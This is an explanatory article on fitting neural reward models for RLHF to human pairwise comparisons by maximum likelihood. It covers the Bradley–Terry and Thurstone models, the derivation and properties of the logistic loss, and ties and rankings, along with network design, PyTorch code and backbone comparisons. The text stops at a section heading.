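# Fitting a neural reward model to human pairwise comparisons by maximum likelihood

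## What a reward model is and why it is fitted to comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, or some other behaviour, and returns a number that is meant to be higher for what people prefer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models using this number in place of human judgments that would be too slow and expensive to collect each time. Developers usually show people two outputs at a time and ask which is better, rather than asking for a number. They then search for weights (the network's adjustable values) that make the recorded answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The assumption that connects the numbers with the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from the 1920s, when a mathematician used it to rate chess players. Because people only compare outputs, it is not obvious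 what a reward of 2.2 means, or whether it means anything except in relation to other rewards.

A prompt x is the input to a language model, and a response y is a possible output. A pairwise comparison records which of two responses, usually to the same prompt, a human annotator judged better. The better response is called the winner and the other the loser. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to a response given its prompt.

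Suppose annotators compare responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A is an explanation of how air scatters blue light more strongly than red, B is a vague remark about sunlight and the atmosphere, and C is the confident but false claim that the sky reflects the sea. Four annotators compare A with B, and three choose A. Four compare B with C, and three choose B. Nobody compares A with C. A reward model that fits these eight judgements should give A the highest number and C the lowest.

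The simplest way to use these scores is to generate several responses and keep the one that scores highest. A more demanding use is to train a policy, here the language model that writes the responses, by adjusting its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game or simulator, which supplies the rewards. The difference is that the developer has to learn the rewards from people. This takes far fewer human judgements than having people score every response. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on two million scored responses, using 5,000 human judgements for style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. Picking the best response requires only the order of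 the rewards, but the size of the differences also matters when training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People use numerical scales inconsistently, which is a drawback of asking annotators for marks out of ten, even if marks seem more direct than comparisons. Food scientists knew about this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, noted that some tasters spread their marks over the whole scale while others kept to one part of it, and that tasters with equally wide ranges could still centre them differently. He also quoted Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink when a third, better sample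 was added. A paired comparison requires only a qualitative decision about two items, so the taster doesn't have to use a numerical scale.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people judging simulated robots found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. Christiano's team also tested whether a network learns better from comparisons or from scores. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size, but neither did consistently better on Atari video games. A program with access to the true score provided the judgments in that test, so the result is evidence about what a network can learn easily but doesn't show how reliable people are.

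Bradley acknowledged a drawback of comparisons, which is that an annotator who prefers A to B does not say by how much. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already found a way to recover the size of the difference in 1927. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* supposes that 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while only 55 per cent call B worse than C. The difference in seriousness between A and B must then be greater than that between B and C. The theory came from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published the same year. An observer who compares the same two items repeatedly does not always give the same answer, so Thurstone assumed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, in a normal distribution. The closer the typical values of two items are, the more often their order reverses. One can therefore convert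 the proportion of judgements going each way into a distance, with the size of the fluctuations as the unit.

To test this, Thurstone had 266 students judge all 171 pairs that can be made from 19 offences. The resulting scale implied that 83 per cent of them would call one offence worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so, though for a few other pairs the error reached eight or nine percentage points. The scale could also contradict a direct vote. A majority of 56 per cent had judged homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked higher once the comparisons with the other offences were included. Thurstone admitted that his theory described one observer judging each pair many times, while his data came from many observers judging each pair once. Reward modelling usually has the same weakness, since it pools the answers of different annotators and treats their disagreement as noise.

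### Likelihood, with a coin and with match results

Thurstone worked out his distances from probability tables. Maximum likelihood is a more general method. Suppose a coin with an unknown chance p of heads lands heads seven times in ten tosses. The probability of that exact sequence of tosses is about 0.0010 if p is 0.5, 0.0022 if p is 0.7, and 0.0005 if p is 0.9. The likelihood of a value of p is the probability of the observed data given that value, not the probability that p has that value. Maximum likelihood picks the value with the highest likelihood, which for this coin is 0.7. People usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, because it turns a long product into a sum with its peak in the same place. Reversing the sign of this logarithm and averaging over the data gives the loss that developers minimise when they train a reward model.

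The mathematician Ernst Zermelo applied the idea to chess in a paper of 1928, which later authors often date to 1929. He wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. As Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that player r beats player s with probability

u_r / (u_r + u_s).

He then looked for the strengths that made the whole table of results most probable, and tried the method on the 1924 New York tournament.

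We can treat the eight judgements about the sky as match results. A beat B three times and lost once, and B had the same record against C. If all three responses have equal strength, each judgement has probability 1/2 and the eight together have probability 1/256, about 0.0039. With strengths of 9, 3 and 1, each favourite wins with probability 3/4, and the likelihood rises to about 0.0111. With strengths of 81, 9 and 1, each favourite wins with probability 9/10. This makes the six expected results more probable, but the two upsets become so improbable that the likelihood falls to about 0.0053. The ratio 9 : 3 : 1 maximises the likelihood. Reward models use the logarithms of strengths, here about 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Since only ratios of strengths enter the formula, strengths of 90, 30 and 10 fit equally well.

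The fit also predicts that A should beat C nine times in ten, although nobody judged that pair. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain, so 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C give 9 to 1 for A over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the statistician I. J. Good with deriving Zermelo's formula from the requirement that odds multiply in this way. The requirement is reasonable, but the eight judgements don't test it.

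### From taste tests to language models

Zermelo's paper had little effect for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of his work, and it is now named after them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest came from taste testing, where there is no natural scale to measure on. In one of their examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, which looks like near indifference. Bradley's analysis traced the differences mainly to disagreement between the judges, so a single set of strengths would not have described either judge well.

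The Bradley–Terry model differs from the simplest form of Thurstone's model only in using a logistic curve instead of a normal one to turn a distance into a probability. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. The use of the Bradley–Terry model spread to animal behaviour, wine tasting and the ranking of academic journals. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, are also based on it.

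Christiano and colleagues applied the model to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They used a neural network for the reward, whereas some of the closest earlier work on learning rewards from human preferences assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. Their annotators, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A tie counted half for each clip, and the researchers left out the pairs that annotators could not compare. The network gave a reward to each moment, and the sum of the rewards over a clip replaced the logarithm of a player's strength in the model.

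People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. For the games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. It is hard to write a reward for backflips by hand, but the researchers taught a simulated robot to do them with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

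Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a version of the language model GPT-2. They asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, so that each reading of a prompt yielded more than one comparison. The formula extends easily to this case, with each response's probability of being chosen equal to its share of the total strength. The judgements were noisy. On sentiment and on one of the summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time and with the hired annotators only 38 to 46 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The summarisers they trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators liked the results very much. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick check of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned the annotators' choices,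 including their use of this shortcut. Thurstone had specified that he was measuring how serious people judged offences to be, and a reward model likewise measures how good annotators judge responses to be.

### Ranking players and predicting rewards

The formula has stayed the same since Zermelo, but its use has changed. Classically, it was used to estimate one number for each of a few players from many matches. Some work on language models still uses it this way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million human comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The players are the language models themselves, and the leaderboard doesn't need to rate a model that has never been compared with another.

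In reward modelling the players are responses, and their number is unlimited. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared once, with one other. Estimating a separate strength for each response from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, N log N is about 1.15 million (the theory leaves a constant factor open), while a typical dataset would hold 50,000 comparisons. Separate strengths also have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate when two responses, A and B, have been compared only with each other and A won, because the likelihood keeps rising as A's strength increases relative to B's. No chain of comparisons connects such a pair to any other response. The policy will also produce new responses during training, which do not exist when annotators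 make their comparisons.

A model can rate something that has never been compared by predicting its strength from features. A sports analyst can guess the strength of a new team from its players and budget, and by 1973 statisticians had built this idea into the Bradley–Terry model, with strength as a weighted sum of known characteristics. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. All prompts and responses share one set of weights, which allows predictions for pairs of prompt and response that were not in the data (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The reward of a new response therefore depends entirely on judgements about other responses and on which of them the network treats as similar, whereas a chess player's rating summarises that player's own games, allowing for the strength of the opponents.

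Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted win probabilities approach the true ones, given enough comparisons, a sufficiently smooth true reward and a network trained close to its best fit. The guarantee holds on average over responses like those in the training data, but a policy that is learning to score well soon writes different ones. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and retraining the reward model on them. This made little difference on the style tasks. On one of the two summarisation datasets, however, annotators preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71 per cent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries.

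## Writing the judgements as a likelihood and a loss

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by first assuming, as Thurstone did, that an annotator forms a noisy impression of each response and picks the one that made the stronger impression. Economists call this a random utility model. The distribution chosen for the noise determines the probability of each possible answer, and the loss follows from these probabilities.

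### From noisy impressions to a win probability

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, write the impressions as

U_A = r_A + ε_A and U_B = r_B + ε_B,

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and each ε is noise. The usual choice for the noise is a Gumbel variable. Its distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and hydrologists use it for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. A standard Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). Suppose that the two noises are independent and have the same spread.

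A wins if U_B is below U_A. Hold U_A at some value u for the moment. The probability that U_B is below u is exp(−exp(r_B − u)), and the probability density of U_A at u is exp(r_A − u) · exp(−exp(r_A − u)). Multiplying the two and integrating over every u gives

P(A wins) = ∫ exp(r_A − u) · exp(−exp(−u) · [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]) du.

Now substitute t = exp(−u). The integral becomes exp(r_A) times the integral of exp(−ct) from zero to infinity, where c = exp(r_A) + exp(r_B), and that second integral equals 1/c. So

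P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is Zermelo's formula with exp(r) as the strength. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A), and writing Δ for the reward difference r_A − r_B, turns it into

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the example about the sky, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by log 3, about 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 3/4, as it should be. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

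*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a quicker way to see the result. If U is a reward r plus standard Gumbel noise, then exp(−U) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at the rate exp(r). The largest U therefore corresponds to the shortest wait. If one event happens at three times the rate of another, it will happen first 75% of the time.

Thurstone placed the noise within a single observer, but it can also come from differences between annotators. Sun and colleagues suppose that each annotator always gives the same answer but has personal biases, so the randomness lies in which annotator gets the pair. The algebra is the same either way. Thurstone also worried about whether the noise in the two impressions is independent. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which does no harm because anything that lifts both impressions equally cancels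 in the comparison. But an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, and this contrast effect does not cancel. Thurstone thought the effect was slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and a page of text is presumably more like those than like a shade of grey.

For pairs alone, the Gumbel assumption is stronger than necessary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming only that the difference between the two noises follows a logistic distribution. But Sun and colleagues point out a difficulty with this assumption when there are three responses. The noise in comparing A with C must equal the sum of the noises in comparing A with B and B with C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Giving each response its own Gumbel noise avoids the contradiction, because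 the comparisons of A with B and B with C then share B's noise and are not independent.

The derivation also set the spread of the noise, s, to one. For general s, the probability is σ(Δ/s), so doubling both s and every reward leaves the annotator's choice probabilities unchanged, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. Fixing s at one is a convention that determines what one unit of reward means.

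### Gaussian noise and Thurstone's curve

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation s for each response. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, with standard deviation √2 · s, so

P(A wins) = Φ(Δ / (√2 · s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the simplest version of Thurstone's law, which he called Case V. He wrote it the other way round, with the distance between two items equal to 1.4142 times the normal score of the observed proportion.

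In the middle, the normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart. With their standard deviations matched, they never differ by more than 0.023, according to *Comments on the Handbook of the Logistic Distribution*. Rescaling one of them slightly, so that one normal unit equals 1.7 logistic units, brings the largest gap below 0.01. Detecting a gap of that size would take several thousand judgements of the same pair, but a reward dataset usually has only one per pair.

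The conversion factor is not quite constant. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, puts it at about 1.6 near even odds and 1.80 where the favourite wins 96 per cent of the time. At Δ = 6, the logistic curve gives the weaker response about one chance in 400, while a normal curve matched with the factor 1.7 gives it about one in 4,800. The two models therefore differ most on rare upsets, where there is least data to choose between them. Statisticians have not settled how much this matters. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work suggesting that the choice of noise makes little difference in applications, but finds that it can significantly affect how accurately the strengths can be estimated. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to a better fit in practice and easier mathematics,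 and the rest of the derivation shows the latter.

### The comparison loss

Take N judgements, and let Δ_i be the winner's reward minus the loser's in the i-th. The model gives that judgement probability σ(Δ_i). If the judgements are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product

σ(Δ_1) · σ(Δ_2) · … · σ(Δ_N).

Independence here means that, once the rewards are known, knowing the outcome of one judgement doesn't help predict the outcome of another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that often fail in practice, and describes it as the absence of annotator effects. An annotator who likes long answers will tend to choose them in every pair, so a hundred judgements from that person provide less information than one judgement each from a hundred people. The product is then no longer the true probability of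 the data. Maximising it can still lead to sensible rewards if each win probability is correct on its own, but there is less evidence than the number of judgements suggests.

The logarithm of the product, with its sign reversed and divided by N, is the comparison loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log σ(Δ_i).

As Lambert stresses, the logarithm must be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different problem. For example, if response A beat response B in three of four comparisons and p is the predicted probability that A wins, the average probability assigned to the four outcomes is (3p + (1 − p))/4, which rises until p reaches 1. The average log probability peaks at p = 3/4, which is A's observed win rate.

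Papers write the loss in two ways that look unrelated. Putting the definition of σ into the first gives the second:

−log σ(Δ) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))] = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

In the right-hand form, when Δ is large and positive, the loss is close to exp(−Δ), which is nearly zero. When Δ is large and negative, the loss is close to −Δ, so the loss on a confident mistake is about the size of the reward difference. The loss takes one line of code. Lambert's version passes the winner's reward minus the loser's to a built-in function for log σ, then averages and changes the sign. The built-in function avoids computing σ first, which could round a tiny probability to zero before the program takes its logarithm.

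This is the loss used in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by applying σ to a weighted sum of features. If the reward is a weighted sum, r = w · φ, where φ is a list of features of a response, then the win probability is σ(w · (φ_A − φ_B)), so fitting the rewards is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. When a neural network computes r, the last step is still to apply σ to the difference in rewards. In machine learning libraries the loss is called binary cross-entropy, and the label is whether the first response won.

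Unlike ordinary logistic regression, this model has no intercept, a constant added before applying σ. Swapping the two responses must turn p into 1 − p, which holds because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ). A constant would break this symmetry by favouring whichever response the annotator saw first. Annotators may have such a bias, and Davidson and Beaver added a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, but that term describes the effect of presentation order, not the quality of either response.

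### The derivative and a worked table

Training changes the rewards in the direction that lowers the loss, so what matters at each step is the slope. Differentiating log(1 + exp(−Δ)) gives −exp(−Δ)/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The fraction equals 1 − σ(Δ), so

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − 1

for a single judgement. The slope is always negative, which means that widening the winner's lead always lowers the loss on that judgement. Its size, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, the one in which the loser wins.

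| Reward difference Δ | Probability of the observed outcome σ(Δ) | Loss −log σ(Δ) | Derivative σ(Δ) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | −0.182 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |

In the first row the model already favours the winner, and the judgement has little effect. In the last row it favours the loser by one unit, and the push is four times as strong. Since Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the push raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount. (In a neural network it reaches the rewards only through the weights, which all responses share.)

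For a single judgement, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in size, however wrong the model is. Under Thurstone's model, the loss grows roughly with the square of a large mistake, so the slope keeps growing too, and an annotator who clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair would affect the fit more.

The derivative also determines where the fit settles. Suppose the scores of A and B can vary freely, and let Δ be A's reward minus B's. Each of A's three wins contributes σ(Δ) − 1 to the total slope, and B's one win contributes σ(Δ). The total is 4σ(Δ) − 3, which is zero when σ(Δ) = 3/4. At that point the predicted number of wins for A, 4σ(Δ), equals the actual number, three. If B had never won, the slope would always be negative and Δ would grow without limit.

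The average loss over the three rows of the table is (0.201 + 0.693 + 1.313)/3, or about 0.736. A model that gives every response the same reward has Δ = 0 for every pair, so it predicts each outcome with probability 1/2. Its loss on every judgement is −log(1/2) = log 2, or about 0.693, whichever response the annotator chose. The three predictions in the table are therefore slightly worse, on average, than those of a model that uses no information about the responses.

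A model can pick the winner in most pairs and still have an average loss above log 2 if it is too confident when it is wrong. For example, a model that gives the winner a lead of 3 in 70 per cent of pairs and a deficit of 3 in the rest has an average loss of about 0.95. We also shouldn't expect the loss to reach zero. For the eight judgements about the sky, the best possible rewards give an average loss of 0.562, because two of the annotators disagreed with the other six and no set of rewards can make both groups' judgements probable.

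### Convexity, and how a network loses it

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no local minimum higher than its lowest point, so a method that keeps going downhill can't get stuck at one. The loss for one judgement has first derivative σ(Δ) − 1 and second derivative σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)). The second derivative is largest at Δ = 0, where it equals 1/4, and it is positive for every Δ, so the loss is convex in Δ.

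The loss is also convex in the scores themselves if each response has its own score, which we can choose freely. Take two lists of scores, s and t, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Each reward difference is one score minus another, so the differences in the mixed list are the same mixture of the differences in s and t. Because the loss on each judgement is convex in Δ, its value at the mixed list is at most λ times its value at s plus 1 − λ times its value at t. Averaging over the judgements preserves this inequality, so the average loss is convex in the scores. The same argument covers scores that are weighted sums of features, because mixing two sets of weights mixes the scores. No minimiser over freely chosen scores is unique, because adding the same constant to every score leaves each Δ, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

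The proof fails for the weights of a neural network, because a mixture of two sets of weights doesn't generally produce the same mixture of their rewards. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, could have the reward a · b · z, where z is a feature that is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Then Δ = ab. If both weights are 1 or both are −1, Δ is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Halfway between those two settings, both weights are 0, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights, since a convex function can't be higher halfway between two points than it is at both of them.

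Real networks have many more weights and such ridges. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum, and their guarantee requires only that training come close to it. Two developers who fit free scores to the same comparisons will get the same reward differences, as long as a best fit exists and the comparisons connect all the responses. They may get different ones if they instead train networks from different starting weights.

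### Rankings and ties

Annotators sometimes put several responses in order instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a complete ranking by treating it as a series of choices: the best response from all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage a response wins with its share of the remaining strength, so for K responses numbered from best to worst

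P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K − 1 of exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + … + exp(r_K)).

The Gumbel assumption also leads to this formula. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire obtains a single factor by replacing all the rivals of a response with the strongest of them, since the largest of several Gumbel variables with equal spread is also a Gumbel variable. With strengths of 9, 3 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 9/13 × 3/4, about 0.52, and its loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Splitting the ranking into three pairs and treating them as independent gives about 0.51, but that model also gives 11 per cent of its probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. When annotators pick only the best of several responses, as Ziegler's did, the likelihood is the first factor alone. Choices among more than two options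 also reveal more about the noise than pairs do. According to Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that this formula requires Gumbel noise.

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, so they have to be handled separately. Christiano's team counted a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the loss ½ log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + ½ log(1 + exp(Δ)) and pulls the two rewards together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier work on chatbot leaderboards did the same, and describes two models that predict ties outright. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a winner only when the difference between the impressions exceeds a threshold, log θ. The first response then wins with probability σ(Δ − log θ), the second wins with probability σ(−Δ − log θ), and the remaining probability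 goes to a tie. Davidson's 1970 model gives the tie its own strength, equal to a constant ν times the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths (the square root of their product). Each outcome's probability is then its strength divided by the sum of all three. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models give equally good responses a one in three chance of a tie. For A against C, with strengths of 9 and 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts a tie 13 per cent of the time and Davidson's 23 per cent. Davidson's model also keeps A's odds of winning to losing at 9 to 1, whereas Rao and Kupper's raises them to about 15.5 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this difference to Davidson's starting point, a rule of Luce's that requires those odds to equal the ratio of the strengths. It is hard to say which model suits language-model responses better, partly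 because data on ties is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a tie model to reward learning without any real human-annotated dataset that included ties, because collecting one is slow and expensive.

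## Building the network that gives the score

The comparison loss works with any function that assigns a number to each response. Developers usually build this function from a pretrained language model. They replace its last layer, which scores every possible next word, with a small layer that has a single output. The pretrained part is called the backbone, and the new layer is called the score head.

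### From text to one number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In most current models, the vector at a given position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole response, and Lambert describes a head that uses this vector as the default design. If h is the vector, the reward is

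r(x, y) = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number, the bias. In the small model Llama-3.2-1B, h has 2,048 entries, so the head adds 2,049 adjustable numbers to a backbone with more than a billion.

To compare responses A and B about the sky, the program joins the prompt to each response and splits both texts into tokens. It fills out the shorter text with padding tokens so that both have the same length. The backbone processes the two texts separately, with the same weights, and the program picks out the vector at the last real token of each. Suppose that the vectors have only three entries, h_A = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and h_B = (0.2, 0.3, 0.8), and that w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.3. Then

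r_A = 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.6,
r_B = 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The reward difference, r_A − r_B, is 0.8, so the model gives A a 69 per cent chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37 and its slope with respect to the difference is −0.31. The gradients that push r_A up and r_B down both pass back through the head into the same backbone, where the program adds them and updates the weights once.

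In the programming library PyTorch, the model and its loss take about a dozen lines:

```python
class RewardModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, backbone, width):
        super().__init__()
        self.backbone = backbone
        self.head = nn.Linear(width, 1, bias=False)

    def forward(self, tokens, mask):
        h = self.backbone(tokens, attention_mask=mask).last_hidden_state
        last = mask.sum(dim=1) - 1
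        rows = torch.arange(len(tokens), device=tokens.device)
        return self.head(h[rows, last]).squeeze(-1)

delta = model(win_tokens, win_mask) - model(lose_tokens, lose_mask)
loss = -F.logsigmoid(delta).mean()
```

The mask is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding, so its sum gives the position of the last real token, as long as the padding comes at the end. If the padding came first, the program would pick the wrong token without reporting an error.

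This code has no bias. Lambert's version keeps one, while the software library vLLM leaves it out of the scoring layer it adds to GPT-2. The comparison loss is the same either way, because

Δ = (w · h_A + b) − (w · h_B + b) = w · (h_A − h_B).

The bias b also gets no gradient from this loss. In the example, r_A contributes −0.31 to the slope with respect to b and r_B contributes +0.31, so the total is zero. Training on comparisons therefore leaves b at its arbitrary starting value unless the developer adds something else that acts on it, such as the optional centring term in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) accordingly use the reward scores in *Or Else* only to compare training methods and do not treat zero as the line between good and bad.

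### What follows from scoring each response separately

The network computes r_A without any information about B, which makes its predictions consistent. Swapping the responses changes only the sign of Δ, and if the model favours A over B and B over C, it must also favour A over C, because r_A > r_B > r_C.

A developer could instead give a network the prompt and both responses as one text and train it to predict the winner. Such a network could check a calculation in one response directly against the other. Unlike separate scores, it could also represent the contrast effect that Thurstone worried about, or circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But as Sun and colleagues point out, it would not give each response its own reward, and its prediction might change with the order of the two responses. Averaging the predictions for both orders would remove the effect of order,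 but the predicted preferences could still be circular.

Scoring each response separately also takes much less computation. Picking the best of 500 responses takes 500 passes through a reward model, whereas comparing every pair would take 124,750 passes, or twice as many if each pair is compared in both orders. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each new response, so a network that only compares responses would need a fixed reference response to compare each new one with.

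### Learning from responses that annotators compare once

Because all responses share one set of weights, training on a single judgement also changes the rewards of other responses. In the three-number example, a training step of size 1 on the head changes w by 0.31 · (h_A − h_B), or (0.124, −0.062, −0.124). If two answers about ocean tides, D and E, have vectors with h_D − h_E = (0.5, 0, −0.3), the same step raises D's reward relative to E's by about 0.10, although nobody has compared either of them with A or B.

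Every judgement is therefore evidence about any pair of responses whose vectors differ in a similar direction. With a fixed backbone and a linear head, 40,000 comparisons have to determine about 2,000 weights rather than a separate strength for each of 80,000 responses. A chess player's rating draws on many games, whereas a response may be judged only once, but thousands of judgements of other responses can make up for this. Annotators' mistakes largely cancel out unless they follow a pattern that the vectors also capture.

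A linear head depends on the backbone's vectors representing what annotators care about. If a true claim and a false one in similar words have almost the same vector, a linear head with moderate weights gives them almost the same reward. Training the backbone as well can move the two vectors apart.

### Choosing the backbone and what to train

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe these choices in unusual detail in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a December report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-weight model already trained to follow instructions, and put a linear head on its last layer. They used 82,000 pairs, including 36,000 from a human-annotated dataset after removing near-ties. They also generated pairs by giving a stronger language model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and using its answer as the worse response. One pass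 through the data in batches of 256 pairs, or about 320 updates, worked better than several passes.

Wang and colleagues compared backbones on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with an agreed better response in each. A model's score is mainly the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly.

| Backbone | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 91.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.22 |
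| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.15 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.08 |
| Qwen3, 14B, thinking mode off | 91.72 |
| Qwen3, 14B, thinking mode on | 46.38 |

The error rate falls by about 40 per cent from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest. Wang and colleagues also found that smaller models depended more on the style of a response than on its overall quality. WorldPM, a 72B model already trained on 15 million preference pairs, did better than the ordinary model early in training, but the ordinary model eventually overtook it. Qwen3 scored below chance as a backbone when its thinking mode was on, which makes it write out its reasoning before answering. Wang and colleagues suspected that their preference data did not suit this mode, and turning it off reversed most of the drop in score.

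Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, also found that larger backbones did better. Accuracy on pairs held out from the training dataset rose from 83.9 per cent with the 0.6B version of Qwen3 to 93.5 per cent with the 32B version. Models of the same size also differed, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 92.6 per cent and Qwen3 8B reaching 90.3 per cent. Qwen3 can evidently make a good backbone, so its failure in thinking mode probably had more to do with the format of the text than with the model.

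Running and training a large backbone is expensive. A cheaper option is to freeze it, which means leaving its weights as they are and training only the head. Rane and colleagues did this on a single consumer graphics card, with a compressed Llama-3.2-1B. Their head was a small network with one hidden layer and about a million weights. (Only the bias of its final layer cancels from the loss, since the hidden layer's biases affect different responses differently.)

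| Recipe | Backbone | Part trained | Pairs | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72B | Whole network | 82,000 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Nikulkov | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B; Llama 3.1, 8B | Whole network | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Rane and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1B | Head only | 8,000 | 3 | 0.0002 |

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Large updates to a pretrained backbone can destroy features that the reward needs, whereas a new head has no learned features to destroy. The model of Rane and colleagues picked the winner in only 60 to 61 per cent of pairs, even though it had trained on those pairs. It is unclear how much of this is due to freezing, because they also used a different dataset with far fewer pairs. Freezing also lets the program compute each vector once and store it, and it makes the loss convex in the weights being trained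 if the head is linear.

Another choice is whether to use the last token's vector or to pool, for example by averaging the vectors at all positions. An average depends less on a single position, but it includes vectors computed before most of the response was available. The prompt's vectors are the same for both responses, so an average should probably leave them out. The last token is often an end-of-text marker. A response that hits the length limit has no such marker, and Wang and colleagues found that unfinished responses typically got low rewards because the reward model had not trained on any. They welcomed this because it discouraged long-winded answers.

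### Scores at earlier tokens

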